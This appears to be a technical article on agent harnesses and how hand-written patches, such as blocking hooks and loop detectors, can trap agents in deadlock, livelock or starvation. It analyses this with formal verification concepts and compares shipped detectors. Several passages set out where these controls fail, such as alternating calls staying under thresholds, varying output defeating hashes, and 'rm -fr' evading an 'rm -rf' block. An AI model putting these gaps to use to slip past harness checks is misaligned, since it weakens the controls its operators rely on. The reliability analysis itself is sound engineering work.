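# How hand-coded fixes to AI agent harnesses create new ways to get stuck

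## What an agent harness does and why developers patch it

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file, run a program or load a web page by itself. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that does these things for it. Developers call that software the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses for programming work. A user describes a bug, and the agent reads the code, edits it and runs the tests until it has a fix or stops without one.

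*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness by what it determines, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, how the agent recovers from failures and when execution may stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a loop, an interface to tools, management of the text the model reads, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys it. A few lines of code that count repetitions and end the run are such a control, but a sentence in the prompt asking the model not to repeat itself is not, because the model can ignore it.

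Developers add many harness controls to fix problems they have seen. For example, a developer sees an agent run the same broken command twenty times and adds a hand-written rule, called a patch, to the harness to prevent this without changing the model. Patches often work, but they also change what the agent can do and when it can stop, so a patch that prevents one way of getting stuck can create another.

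### The agent cycle

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's harness runs. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a directory. If the reply is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

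Codex sends the full history with every request because any information the model needs at step 40 has to be in that step's prompt. The prompt must fit in the context window, which has a fixed size that a long task can fill. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness as a context-management system that aims to supply everything useful at each step and nothing irrelevant or misleading.

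In its plain form, the cycle ends only when the model's output ends it. Most frameworks let developers add other stopping conditions, and *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits, budgets and recursion limits. But in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026), Wei counted the plain form in 42 of 70 open-source agent projects. Wei objected that after a failed step, it lets the model choose between retrying, skipping and replanning, with no limit on the number of attempts.

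Some developers also run an outer loop around the cycle. *The Coming Loop*, a 2026 essay by the programmer Armin Ronacher, describes harnesses that check whether the work is finished when the model outputs "I am done". These harnesses may continue the session, inject another message or start over with a modified context.

### How an agent comes to repeat a failing call

In an invented example, a travel agent built on a language model has to find a flight on 3 March, but the search tool accepts dates only in the form 2027-03-03.

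| Step | Call the model writes | Result the harness appends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_airport(city="Lisbon")` | `LIS` |
| 2 | `search_flights(to="LIS", date="3 March")` | `Error: invalid value for date` |
| 3 | `search_flights(to="LIS", date="3 March")` | `Error: invalid value for date` |
| 4 | `search_flights(to="LIS", date="3 March")` | `Error: invalid value for date` |

Nothing in the cycle prevents step 5 from repeating step 4. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small models and found that such repetition came mostly from how the harness records failures, rather than from the model misreading the error message.

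Gumaan's measurement compares two probabilities: that the model writes the faulty call before any attempt, and that it writes the same call again after the harness has recorded the failure. With C for the context, a for the faulty call, o for the error message and π for the model's probability of writing a given text, the "corrective gain" is

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C followed by a and o).

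G is positive if the record of a failure helps, but it was negative for all six models. When the models chose among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that reported neither success nor failure. The repetition effect remained almost as strong, and the presence of the failed call's text accounted for 83% of it. Language models tend to copy strings in their context, and the harness had put the wrong string there. This explains why two obvious repairs failed. Adding an instruction not to repeat the call did not change the measured repetition. Deleting the failed attempt and retrying multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, because the model was then working from the same context that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a generated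 description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial agents, and the copying effect may be weaker in those. But larger models also repeat themselves. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical call in 30–45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks when it planned one step at a time. When it planned the whole sequence in advance, it did so in 1.9% of tasks on one benchmark and 5.9% on the other. These figures overstate how often agents get stuck, because they include cases where the agent repeated a call once and then moved on.

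Exact repetition is also the easiest kind to recognise. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) monitored 1,080 runs for clumsy tool use and found exact repetition in 34. The monitor flagged 570 runs for fixation on a single strategy, although a language model judge rejected 700 of the 1,841 individual flags. Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, calls this fixation a "doom loop", in which the agent makes small variations on the same broken approach, more than ten times in some runs, so its calls may all differ.

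### Reflexion and the first stuck-agent rule

Developers met the problem as soon as they let models run in a loop. Harrison Chase, chief executive of the agent-software company LangChain, told VentureBeat in 2026 that AutoGPT, an open-source agent from 2023, had the same architecture as today's leading agents but faded quickly because its models could not run reliably in a loop. *Reflexion*, a 2023 paper by Shinn, Labash and Gopinath, described a rule for detecting a stuck agent. After every action, a short function checked whether the agent had taken the same action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions in all. If so, a language model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, and the harness stored it, reset the environment and started a new trial. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only simulation, the agent solved 130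 of 134 tasks within 12 trials.

The comparison run used the same detector and resets but skipped the reflection, and it reached only 75%, which shows that the improvement depended on the reflection. Gumaan's later result suggests that this is because a stored reflection changes the context, while a reset alone restores the old one.

ALFWorld was also a low-risk place to test such a rule. Nearly all of its tasks could be finished within 30 actions, and the experimenters could reset the environment, whereas an agent can't take back an email it has sent. With the same limit, a task that needs 40 actions would fail on every trial, and after each one the agent would reflect on a mistake it had not made.

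### Where a patch can act

Harnesses now let developers attach their own rules at fixed points. Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the manual for this feature of Claude Code, lists more than thirty events that can trigger a rule. Five moments in the cycle matter for an agent that gets stuck.

A rule can block a call before it runs. Anthropic's worked example is a short script that looks for the text `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a directory and everything in it. When the model requests `rm -rf /tmp/build`, the script returns a refusal, the harness cancels the call, and the model receives the reason and continues. Such a rule can be coarse. The script blocks this deletion even though a temporary build directory is usually safe to delete, and it doesn't catch `rm -fr`, which does the same thing and goes through only the ordinary permission check. A rule can also alter a call instead of refusing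 it. The harness in *Harness-R1* (2026), by Shao, Zhang and colleagues, lets patches rewrite a proposed action before it reaches the environment.

After a result comes back, a rule can inspect it, count it or change how the harness records it. For example, Gumaan's rule replaces a failed call with a description. Trivedy's loop detector counts the edits to each file and, after a set number, adds a sentence suggesting that the model reconsider its approach.

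When the context fills, the harness has to remove something. Once the conversation passes a threshold length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, a step known as compaction. Anything the list omits is no longer in the model's context, possibly including the record that an approach has already failed.

A rule can keep an agent working after the model signals that it is done. Trivedy's harness intercepts the agent before it exits and reminds it to check its work against the task description. The reminder addresses the most common failure in the recorded runs, in which the agent wrote a solution, reread the code, decided it looked fine and stopped without testing it.

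Finally, a rule can influence what the agent tries next. Shao and colleagues let patches add guidance to the context just before the model chooses an action. Gumaan tested a stricter method that prevents the model from writing a string that failed before. Other harnesses prioritize actions the agent has rarely taken.

### Why developers patch instead of retraining

Many developers patch the harness because it is the only part of the agent they can change. They use the model through a company's online service, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay on the company's machines.

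Even when developers have access to a model's weights, retraining requires suitable data, hardware and new testing. Shinn and colleagues cited the scarcity of good training data as a reason not to retrain the model. A patch to the harness can be a dozen lines long and takes effect on the next run. Trivedy's team collected records of failed runs, looked for recurring errors, changed the harness and ran the benchmark again. *DarwinX* (2026) also cites oversight as a reason, since people can read a change to a harness and see what it does, but cannot do this with a change to the weights.

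Patching is convenient, but some improvements require training. *SIA* (2026), which combined the two, found that training helped a model tell apart neighbouring criminal charges, such as different kinds of theft, without any hint in the prompt. A loop detector cannot supply that sort of knowledge. Shao and colleagues compared the two methods on shopping, household and database tasks, and found that training helped more than patches but that using both worked best. Their 9-billion-parameter model solved 44.3% of tasks on average without patches or fine-tuning (further training on the tasks), 53.6% with patches, 59.2% with fine-tuning, and 64.2% with both. A second model, trained to write patches, had read the failures from a batch of tasks before the agent ran the same batch again. Hand-written rules may well achieve less on new tasks.

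### What patches achieve

The gains can be large. Trivedy's changes raised a coding agent's score on Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 52.8% to 66.5%, or roughly twelve more tasks, with the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex. Trivedy reports only the combined effect of the changes, with no separate figure for the loop detector, and says that it "can help" but that the model may still continue down the same path. *StarHarness* (2026) used an automated search to improve a harness for enterprise tasks, then tested the improved harness, unchanged, on other models. Scores rose in all twelve pairings of model and benchmark. GPT-5.5, for example, went from 37.8% to 48.5% on EnterpriseOps-Gym.

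*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three general-purpose coding harnesses across several models and found that the better harness for one model could be the worse one for another. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a harness tuned to a family of tasks can beat an untuned one with many models, while the differences between competent general harnesses are smaller and less stable. The result for general harnesses is the safer guide to the effect of a single hand-written rule, because developers usually write such a rule to fix a fault they saw in one model on one kind of task. Some rules do harm. When Shao and colleagues added a fixed procedure that made the agent criticise and revise its own output, rewards fell on all three of their benchmarks.

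A patch can improve average performance and still trap the agent in particular cases. Trivedy's detector counts edits to a file, so an agent that carefully rewrites a long file section by section produces the same count as one going in circles. The mistake does little harm there because the rule only adds a sentence that the model can ignore. If a developer turns the rule into a forced stop, the same mistake ends useful work. A completion check that requires passing tests has a different weakness. If the test machine is broken, nothing the agent does can satisfy the check, and the harness keeps sending it back. Computer scientists have names for the ways a system with reasonable rules can stop making progress, including deadlock, livelock and starvation.

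A rule that was right when a developer wrote it may also not stay right. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes how engineers added context resets for a model that tended to finish its work too early, then found that the next model didn't have this habit and the resets were no longer useful. Harness developers therefore have to ask when a rule that removes one failure adds another, and whether they can tell before they put the rule into use.

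## Defining deadlock, livelock and starvation for a patched agent

Deadlock, livelock and starvation are terms from the study of programs that run side by side and share memory, files or processor time. Applying them to an agent requires a description exact enough to determine whether a run can continue and whether continuing can accomplish anything. Computer scientists usually use a transition system for this. Van Glabbeek and Höfner's *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) defines a transition system as a set of states, transitions that each lead from one state to another, and one or more initial states. A run is a path through the states from an initial one.

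A patched agent's state consists of the context the model will receive next, the condition of the environment, and any data the patch stores, such as a count of identical calls. The system moves to a new state when the model writes a call, the environment changes, or the patch intervenes.

Nobody can predict what the model will write, so the transition system contains a transition for each kind of call the model could make and leaves open which one occurs. This makes the model a nondeterministic chooser. *AgentVerify* (2026), a framework for checking agents, treats the model this way, as an "oracle" inside a finite-state machine that comes from the harness. A conclusion that holds for every possible choice then holds for any model a developer plugs in.

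### A build that needs six checks

Suppose an agent has to report when a software build has finished. It calls `check_build()`, and the build server returns "running" for the first five calls and "finished" for the sixth. The server doesn't notify the agent when the build finishes, so the agent is right to repeat the same call.

A developer saw an agent repeat a broken command and patched the harness. The harness now runs the first four identical calls in a task, blocks every later one, and adds a warning to the context: "Repeated call blocked. Wait for the result." In the diagram, C3 means that three checks have run, and DONE means that the agent has read "finished".

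```
Without the patch
C0 → C1 → C2 → C3 → C4 → C5 → DONE

With the patch
C0 → C1 → C2 → C3 → C4 → BLOCKED ⇄ WARNED → WAITING
```

At C4 the model writes its fifth check. The patch blocks it (BLOCKED) and the harness shows the model the warning (WARNED). The model can then write the check again, which leads back to BLOCKED, or follow the warning and end its turn until the result arrives (WAITING). This patch counts checks over the whole task, so calls to other tools would not change the count and the diagram leaves them out.

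A second task, updating the project's changelog, is queued behind the build. The harness works on one task at a time, like the plain agent cycle, which Wei describes as a scheduler with at most one active unit of work.

### Three ways to get stuck

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with symbols for time. Owicki and Lamport used it in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* to prove that a program eventually reaches some desirable state. F p means that p holds now or at some later point in the run, and G p means that p holds from now on. GF p means that p keeps recurring forever, and FG p means that p becomes permanently true at some point. The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

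In the table, "end" means that the agent reaches the goal or stops properly, for example by telling the user that it has given up.

| Fault | Definition | Formula | In the build example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | The run reaches a state, other than an end, that no transition leaves | F dead | The agent stays in WAITING |
| Livelock | The agent keeps acting and never reaches an end | GF act ∧ G ¬end | BLOCKED, WARNED, BLOCKED, WARNED, … |
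| Starvation | From some point on, a task is ready and never runs | FG (ready ∧ ¬running) | The changelog stays in the queue |

The first two formulas are close to those in *The Singularity Theory of Concurrent Programs* (2025), which writes freedom from deadlock as ¬FG deadlock. This is equivalent to ¬F dead, because a run that reaches a deadlock never leaves it.

In the WAITING state, the agent is waiting for a message and the server is waiting for a call, though no component has crashed. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) represents the same situation among several agents with an arrow from each sleeping agent to the agent whose reply it needs. Deadlock occurs when every agent is asleep and at least one arrow remains. The paper's design avoids this because a request always wakes its recipient and cancels whatever the recipient was waiting for, so some agent is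 always awake. The build agent lacks this protection because it went to sleep without making a request that the server would answer.

Livelock is harder to notice from outside. A watchdog that looks for silence will catch the agent in WAITING but miss the agent that alternates between BLOCKED and WARNED, because that agent produces a new call every few seconds, and its owner pays for each one. Writers on agents sometimes use "deadlock" for both. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) uses it for circular delegation, in which agent A delegates a task to agent B, which delegates it back to A. This is a deadlock if each agent is waiting for the other's result, but it is a livelock if they keep passing the task back and forth, and a rule that detects idle agents will then miss it.

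The changelog task starves in either case. However, "starvation" usually implies that other work is getting done, and an agent stuck on one build gets hardly any done. A clearer example is a harness that always puts builds first while new builds keep arriving. The agent may complete every build and never get to the changelog.

### Safety and liveness

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the requirements on concurrent programs into two classes. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. These properties generalised what programmers already proved about ordinary programs, that they give no wrong answer and that they finish. Lamport later wrote that he took the names from Petri nets, a notation for describing concurrent processes.

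Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. Let P be the set of runs that satisfy a property, σ a complete run and σᵢ its first i states. P is a safety property if every violation becomes irreparable at some definite point:

if σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β.

P is a liveness property if no partial run is ever beyond repair:

for every partial run α, there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

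"Never delete a file outside the project" is a safety property because any violation happens at a specific step in the run's log. "Eventually report the build result" is a liveness property. The agent could still report the result after a thousand blocked calls, so no finite log can prove a violation.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the instruction "deploy the program once the tests pass" forbids deploying earlier and requires that the deployment eventually happen. They classify termination and freedom from starvation as liveness properties, and freedom from deadlock as a safety property.

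A patch that only forbids actions removes transitions and adds none, so every partial run of the patched agent is one the unpatched agent could have made. If the unpatched agent can never delete a file outside the project, neither can the patched one. Forbidding actions therefore cannot break a safety property about what the agent does, and an agent forbidden from taking any action satisfies every such property.

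A ban can break liveness properties. Without the fifth check, every run that used to reach DONE stops at C4. A ban can also break safety properties that require the agent to keep going or to finish by a deadline. Freedom from deadlock is one of these, because stopping early is a new behaviour. Alpern and Schneider represent a halted run as one that repeats its last state forever, and the unpatched agent never stayed at C4 forever. A developer who checks only that the agent no longer does the bad thing will miss these failures.

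Most real patches also add something. The cycle between BLOCKED and WARNED doesn't exist in the unpatched system, and it appears because the harness reports the refusal to the model and asks for another action. A silent ban would have produced only the deadlock. Feedback gives the model a chance to find another route, but the model may not find one. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents completed customer-service tasks after a safety check had blocked at least one of their actions. The rate ranged from 21% on simpler tasks to almost zero on complex ones. Some of those agents would have failed anyway, since tasks in which a model proposes a forbidden action are probably hard, and the study's two models were small. Still, these figures are no reason to assume that a blocked agent will reach the goal.

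Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* determines which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. Basin (2012) summarises the result as showing that only safety properties can be enforced this way. This limit applies to monitors that can only halt the program. A harness can also insert actions, which lets it enforce some liveness requirements. For example, a timer that wakes the agent in WAITING removes a deadlock that no additional ban could remove.

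Designers of agent systems often verify safety first and leave liveness for later. *Token Coherence* (2026) presents a protocol that keeps shared documents consistent when several agents edit them. A model checker, a program that explores every reachable state, examined about 2,400 states for three agents and found no deadlock or safety violation. The check did not cover liveness, which here means that an agent that requests a document eventually receives it. Delivery depends on two assumptions about the surrounding system, and if either fails, the agent can wait indefinitely.

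### Supervisors that keep the goal reachable

Engineers who automate factories face a similar problem, since a controller that prevents collisions can also halt production. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) surveys a theory of such controllers. It calls the uncontrolled system the plant and the controller the supervisor. After each event, the supervisor determines which events may happen next, but it can disable only controllable events. A machine breakdown, for example, is uncontrollable. Similarly, a patch to an agent can disable a tool call but not a server error or a user's failure to reply.

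Ramadge and Wonham mark the states that represent completed tasks. A system is nonblocking if, after any sequence of events that can occur in it, it is in a marked state or can still reach one.

In one example, a cat and a mouse live in a maze of five rooms connected by one-way doors, each of which only one of the animals can use. A supervisor can lock any door except one, which always stays open. It must keep the animals out of the same room, make sure both can always return to where they started, and otherwise leave them as much freedom as possible. The method first deletes every state in which the animals share a room, then every state from which they cannot return to the start. It then repeatedly removes any behaviour that could break these requirements through an event the supervisor cannot prevent. Under the resulting rules, either animal may leave its room first. The supervisor then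 shuts the other one in and, if the mouse is the one roaming, locks the mouse out of rooms with no way back.

A hand-written patch typically makes only the first deletion. The developer identifies the bad states, such as a long series of identical calls, and forbids the step that leads into them, but doesn't then look for states that can no longer reach the goal. In the build example, that search would have shown that the agent can't reach DONE even from C0, before it makes its first call, because DONE requires six checks and the patch permits only four.

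A milder patch counts only consecutive identical calls, so any different call resets the count. From WARNED, the model can list the files in a directory, which does nothing except reset the count, then make the fifth and sixth checks and reach DONE. If the harness also wakes the agent from WAITING after ten minutes and lets it choose again, every state has a path to DONE, and the patch is a nonblocking supervisor.

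The formulas in the table above cannot express this condition because they describe single runs, and whether "a path still exists" depends on the alternatives to a run. Branching-time logic adds A for "on every path" and E for "on some path". The nonblocking condition becomes AG EF done, which requires that some path lead to done from every reachable state. Allegrini and colleagues list 30 properties for systems of several agents, including that a reply to the user is always possible, which they write as EF(reply), without the AG. Checked at the start of a run, that formula requires only one path to a reply from the starting state, so a system can satisfy it and still have many states from which no reply can be reached.

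Computing a supervisor takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of components. Ramadge and Wonham also show that two nonblocking supervisors may block when they run together, so a developer can't rule out blocking in a set of patches by testing each one alone.

### Fairness and chance

The milder patch leaves the exit open, but the model may never take it. To conclude that it eventually will, we need an assumption about its choices, called a fairness assumption. Weak fairness requires that an action eventually happens if it stays possible from some point on. Strong fairness requires this even if the action only becomes possible again and again, with gaps in between. In the build example, listing files is possible at WARNED but not at BLOCKED, where the harness is about to deliver the warning, so the endless cycle satisfies weak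 fairness but violates strong fairness.

Van Glabbeek and Höfner show the same gap with a clerk who serves customers at three windows. If the clerk only ever serves the first window, weak fairness still holds, because the clerk cannot start on another customer while serving one. Strong fairness would require the clerk to serve the other windows too, but it would not help the changelog task. A fair scheduler chooses between tasks when the agent becomes free, and an agent stuck on the build never becomes free.

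Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that if a system has finitely many states and every transition is subject to strong fairness, the system is certain to reach its goal exactly when the goal is reachable from every state the system can get into. This reachability requirement is the nonblocking condition for supervisors. It also guarantees that a finite-state system reaches its goal with probability 1 when every transition has a fixed probability greater than zero.

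Suppose that on each cycle through BLOCKED and WARNED the model makes a different call with probability 0.02, independently of what happened before. The probability that it is still stuck after n cycles is

0.98ⁿ,

which shrinks towards zero, so an endless loop has probability zero. But 0.98⁵⁰ is about 0.36, which means that 36% of runs are still stuck after 50 cycles. After 100 cycles the figure is 13%, and it takes 228 to bring it below 1%. A proof that the agent eventually escapes is compatible with all of this.

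The assumption of a constant 2% may also be too optimistic. Gumaan's experiments with small models found that a failed call in the context made the model more likely to write the same call again, and every cycle adds another copy. If, for illustration, the chance of escape halved each cycle, from 0.02 to 0.01 to 0.005 and so on, about 96% of runs would never escape, even though the model would have some chance of taking the exit on every cycle. The theorem does not cover this case because it applies only to systems with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and a run whose context keeps growing never returns to an earlier state. Van Glabbeek and Höfner identify this as the exception, since a run in an infinite system can move away from its goal forever without violating strong fairness.

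They also warn against assuming fairness by default. In one example, Bob keeps phoning Alice, who can either answer or do something else. Every fairness assumption they had considered up to that point implies that Bob eventually gets through, but Alice may have decided never to speak to him again. They accept such assumptions in special cases, such as a protocol that resends messages over an unreliable line, where it is reasonable to expect some message to arrive. A model that has just read its own failed call several times seems closer to Alice than to the unreliable line.

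### Bounded liveness

Developers therefore need a stronger guarantee than "eventually". Bounded liveness requires the good thing to happen within a stated number of steps. *AgentVerify* includes an operator for this, "bounded eventually", and a monitor that enforces it with deadlines. When a critical action needs a person's confirmation, for example, the monitor records the step by which the confirmation must arrive. If it hasn't arrived by then, the monitor raises an alert and can pause the agent.

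Such a monitor is possible because the bound turns a liveness property into a safety property. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, "the run ends within 50 steps" is a safety property because no continuation can repair a run that is still going after step 50. The bound also makes proofs easier. Proving ordinary liveness usually requires finding a quantity that keeps shrinking until the goal is reached, and a step budget provides one.

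Hou and colleagues stress that a loop is a fault only when no effective limit covers the path by which results feed back into further calls. If a harness limits only executed tool calls, the limit doesn't stop the cycle between BLOCKED and WARNED, because the harness executes none of the refused calls.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026) shows how to bound a whole process. It describes a protocol by which agents propose and dispute entries in a shared knowledge base. Every unfinished state has a timeout that retracts the entry, and the protocol caps how often agents may dispute an entry and how often they may resubmit it. Because every wait and every cycle is limited, the designers can calculate the longest possible path in advance. The protocol guarantees a decision on each entry, though that decision may be a retraction.

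Agents need the same compromise. A harness can't guarantee that a build finishes within 50 steps, but it can guarantee that by then the user has either the result or a report that the agent gave up. Choosing N is still hard. The patch in the build example set a limit of four checks, and an agent that stopped properly after the fourth would avoid both the deadlock and the livelock but still fail a task that needed two more calls.

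### Whether a language model fits into a finite-state machine

A language model has far more possible contexts than an eight-state diagram has states, though the number is still finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and a window of 200,000 tokens, there are 10^1,000,000 full contexts. No program can examine that many, and the environment adds more states. Any usable state diagram of an agent therefore has to treat some different states as the same.

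*AgentVerify* maps each event to one of about 120 states, according to the kind of operation and the tool or memory location involved. If the states are too fine, there are too many to check, but states that are too coarse can't express the requirement being checked. For example, a single state for "editing a file" can't show whether the edits make progress. Trivedy's edit counter has the same weakness.

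Some conclusions about the merged model also hold for the real system. If the merged model keeps every transition the real system can make, each real run corresponds to some run of the merged model. So if no run of the merged model reaches DONE, no real run does either, even with a more capable language model. The verdict on the original build patch relies on this reasoning, as do proofs that an agent never takes a forbidden action.

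Claims that something remains possible are less reliable, because a path in the merged model may join steps that no real run can take in sequence. The milder patch counts as nonblocking because the agent can make some other call, but it can't if the developer has given it only the `check_build()` tool. Merging also discards probabilities, so an exit that the agent takes nine times out of ten looks the same as one it takes once in a thousand runs.

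The formulas also describe infinite runs, but real runs end. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, uses a version of temporal logic for finite runs, in which "eventually" means before the record ends. The review found that the guarantees from monitoring agents at run time cover only single steps or short stretches. A trap can last longer than that, and every step in it may be harmless.

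The patch also merges states, and often merges more of them than a verifier would. The loop detector in the build example stores only one number. After four checks, that number is the same whether the build will finish at the sixth check or the server has hung and will return "running" forever. Blocking the fifth call is sensible only if the server has hung, and the detector would need information beyond the calls and their results to know that.

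## How loop detectors decide that an agent is stuck

A loop detector is a patch that checks an agent's recent calls or text and raises an alarm when they appear to repeat without progress. It can interrupt an agent that was making progress (a false stop) or let a stuck agent carry on (a missed loop). Most detectors are simple enough that you can work out on paper which runs will set them off.

### Signatures, windows and thresholds

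A typical detector does four things after each tool call:

1. It builds a signature, a fingerprint of the call. This is usually a hash, a short string computed from the tool's name, its arguments and sometimes its result. Equal inputs give equal hashes, while changing a single character gives a completely different one.
2. It adds the signature to a window of the last W signatures and drops the oldest.
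3. It counts how often a signature occurs in the window.
4. It raises an alarm if the count reaches a threshold k.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector that hashes each call's tool name and arguments, keeps the 20 most recent hashes and catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. The developers added it after watching agents repeat the same call, such as trying to read a file that didn't exist. One of their older safeguards counted consecutive reads of any file, so it couldn't distinguish an agent stuck on one missing file from an agent working through twenty real ones. It also took many more steps to react than the new detector.

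Small differences in how a detector counts have large effects. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook, recommends breaking the loop if the same call appears k times. The accompanying formula, for a run that has reached step t, is

loop detected ⟺ there are steps i < j ≤ t with hash(actionᵢ) = hash(actionⱼ) and j − i ≤ W.

The formula has no repeat threshold k, so the detector fires on the first repeat. Suppose an agent reads a configuration file, edits it and reads it again to check the edit. Calls 1 and 3 have the same hash, so any window of two or more steps counts them as a loop. Once the condition is true, it stays true, because i and j range over the whole run. An agent that repeated one call at step 5 still counts as looping at step 500.

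A version that matches the textbook's prose counts only recent steps. With sᵢ for the signature of call i,

cₜ = the number of steps i with t − W < i ≤ t and sᵢ = sₜ,

and the detector raises an alarm at step t if cₜ ≥ k. The common rule "k identical calls in a row" is the special case W = k.

A detector that ends every run at the first repeated call would stop many runs that would have succeeded. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on CodeGym, a set of programming problems converted into tool-use tasks. It counted a run as looping if it contained even one repeated call that returned the same result as before. Looping runs failed more often than others, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 52% of the tasks in which it looped, against 88% of the rest. The small open model Qwen3-8B solved only 15% of its looping tasks, so stopping it at the first repeat would have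 prevented fewer successes.

### Four shipped designs

The open-source coding agent OpenCode uses one of the simplest rules, which is triggered when the agent calls the same tool three times in a row with identical arguments. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has two checks. The first looks for consecutive identical calls. Its threshold is five, according to a code comment in *koda-core 0.2.9*, another agent that copied the number. The second uses a language model to judge from the recent turns whether the agent is stuck.

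Crush, a coding agent from Charm, includes the tool's result in the signature. Its source file *loop_detection.go* checks the last ten steps and reports a loop if any signature occurs more than five times. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can run commands and send messages, has the most elaborate of these designs. According to OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, the assistant keeps the last 30 calls and applies several thresholds, with separate checks for alternating calls and for tools that poll a running process.

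The last column of the table applies each rule to the build from the previous section, whose first five checks all return "running".

| Harness | What the signature contains | When the alarm goes off | Build that needs six checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Name and arguments | 3 identical calls in a row | Alarm at the third check |
| Gemini CLI | Name and arguments | 5 identical calls in a row; also a language model's verdict, from turn 40 | Alarm at the fifth check |
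| Crush | Name, arguments and result | More than 5 equal signatures in 10 steps | No alarm |
| OpenClaw | Name and arguments for a warning, results as well for a block | Warning at 10 repeats, block at 20, overall breaker at 30; also two alternating calls | No alarm |

The two harnesses with the lowest thresholds wrongly flag an ordinary wait as a loop. Higher thresholds avoid this but let a stuck agent waste more calls. OpenClaw's detector is off by default. The project recommends it for smaller models and considers it rarely necessary for the strongest ones.

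OpenClaw also documents a simpler guard, on by default, that compares each call with the previous one. It adds a note to the result of the third identical call in a row and ends the turn at the twentieth. Because it doesn't compare results, it would end the turn after twenty identical checks on a slow but working build, just as it would after twenty identical calls that failed.

Crush's detector allows the six-check build, but a seventh check would exceed its limit of five identical replies, because six would be "running". The detector also doesn't look for loops until the run has ten steps, so it can raise the alarm after the wait is over. If the agent makes its seven checks at the start of the run, reads "finished" and then makes three other calls, the six "running" signatures are still in the window at step 10 and the alarm goes off.

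Loop detectors can also miss an agent that is stuck alternating between two calls. If the agent repeats A, B, A, B and gets the same two results each time, each signature appears five times in Crush's ten-step window, which is below the alarm threshold however long the loop continues. In general, a cycle of p different calls puts each signature into a window of W steps at most ⌈W/p⌉ times (W/p, rounded up). To catch a two-call cycle in ten steps, Crush would have to raise its alarm at five equal signatures, but then a build that the agent checks six times could also set it off. OpenCode's rule misses every alternation because it requires three identical calls in a row.

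A detector can catch cycles without lowering its general threshold if it has a separate rule for them. The *agent stuck detector* in OpenHands, another open-source coding agent, flags two call-and-result pairs that alternate for six cycles. It also flags four repeats of an action with the same result, three repeats of an action that ends in an error, and three consecutive messages from the agent without progress. The four-repeat rule would raise a false alarm at the fourth check of the build. The alternation rule covers only pairs, so it would miss a cycle of three calls.

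### What belongs in a signature

If a signature includes only a call's name and arguments, the detector counts the call as a repeat even when it returns something new. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with frequent compaction and found that 29.9% of the calls that repeated an earlier name and arguments returned a new result. Rechecking something after changing it is normal work, so the detector is wrong to count these calls as repeats. The share will differ for other models and tasks.

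Including the result solves this problem, but results often contain details that change on every call even when nothing relevant has changed. When a command fails twice in the same way, each attempt still has a different process number and takes a slightly different time. If these details go into the hash, the two failures get different signatures and the count never rises above one. OpenClaw therefore removes the duration, process number, session number and working directory before hashing the result of a command. It keeps the exit code, the output and whether the command timed out.

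Before comparing the results of sent messages, OpenClaw's detector removes the message number, file number and timestamp. If an agent sends the same message forty times, the forty results are then identical and the detector can count them, whereas the numbers would have made each one unique. The documentation says the removal keeps "sent" results from looking identical, but it has the opposite effect. It also means the detector could mistake a legitimate repeated message, such as a daily reminder, for a loop. OpenClaw limits this risk by counting within a single run when it can identify the run, so the next day's reminder starts from zero.

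Stripping known fields doesn't remove details that vary within the output. Many test programs print a line such as "3 failed in 0.41s". The next attempt may take 0.43 seconds, which changes the hash even though the same three tests failed. Crush has this weakness too, since it hashes the full text of the result. It also combines all the calls the agent makes in one step into a single signature, so if the agent repeats a failing call alongside another call that keeps changing, no two steps match.

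### False stops in Gemini CLI and Cursor

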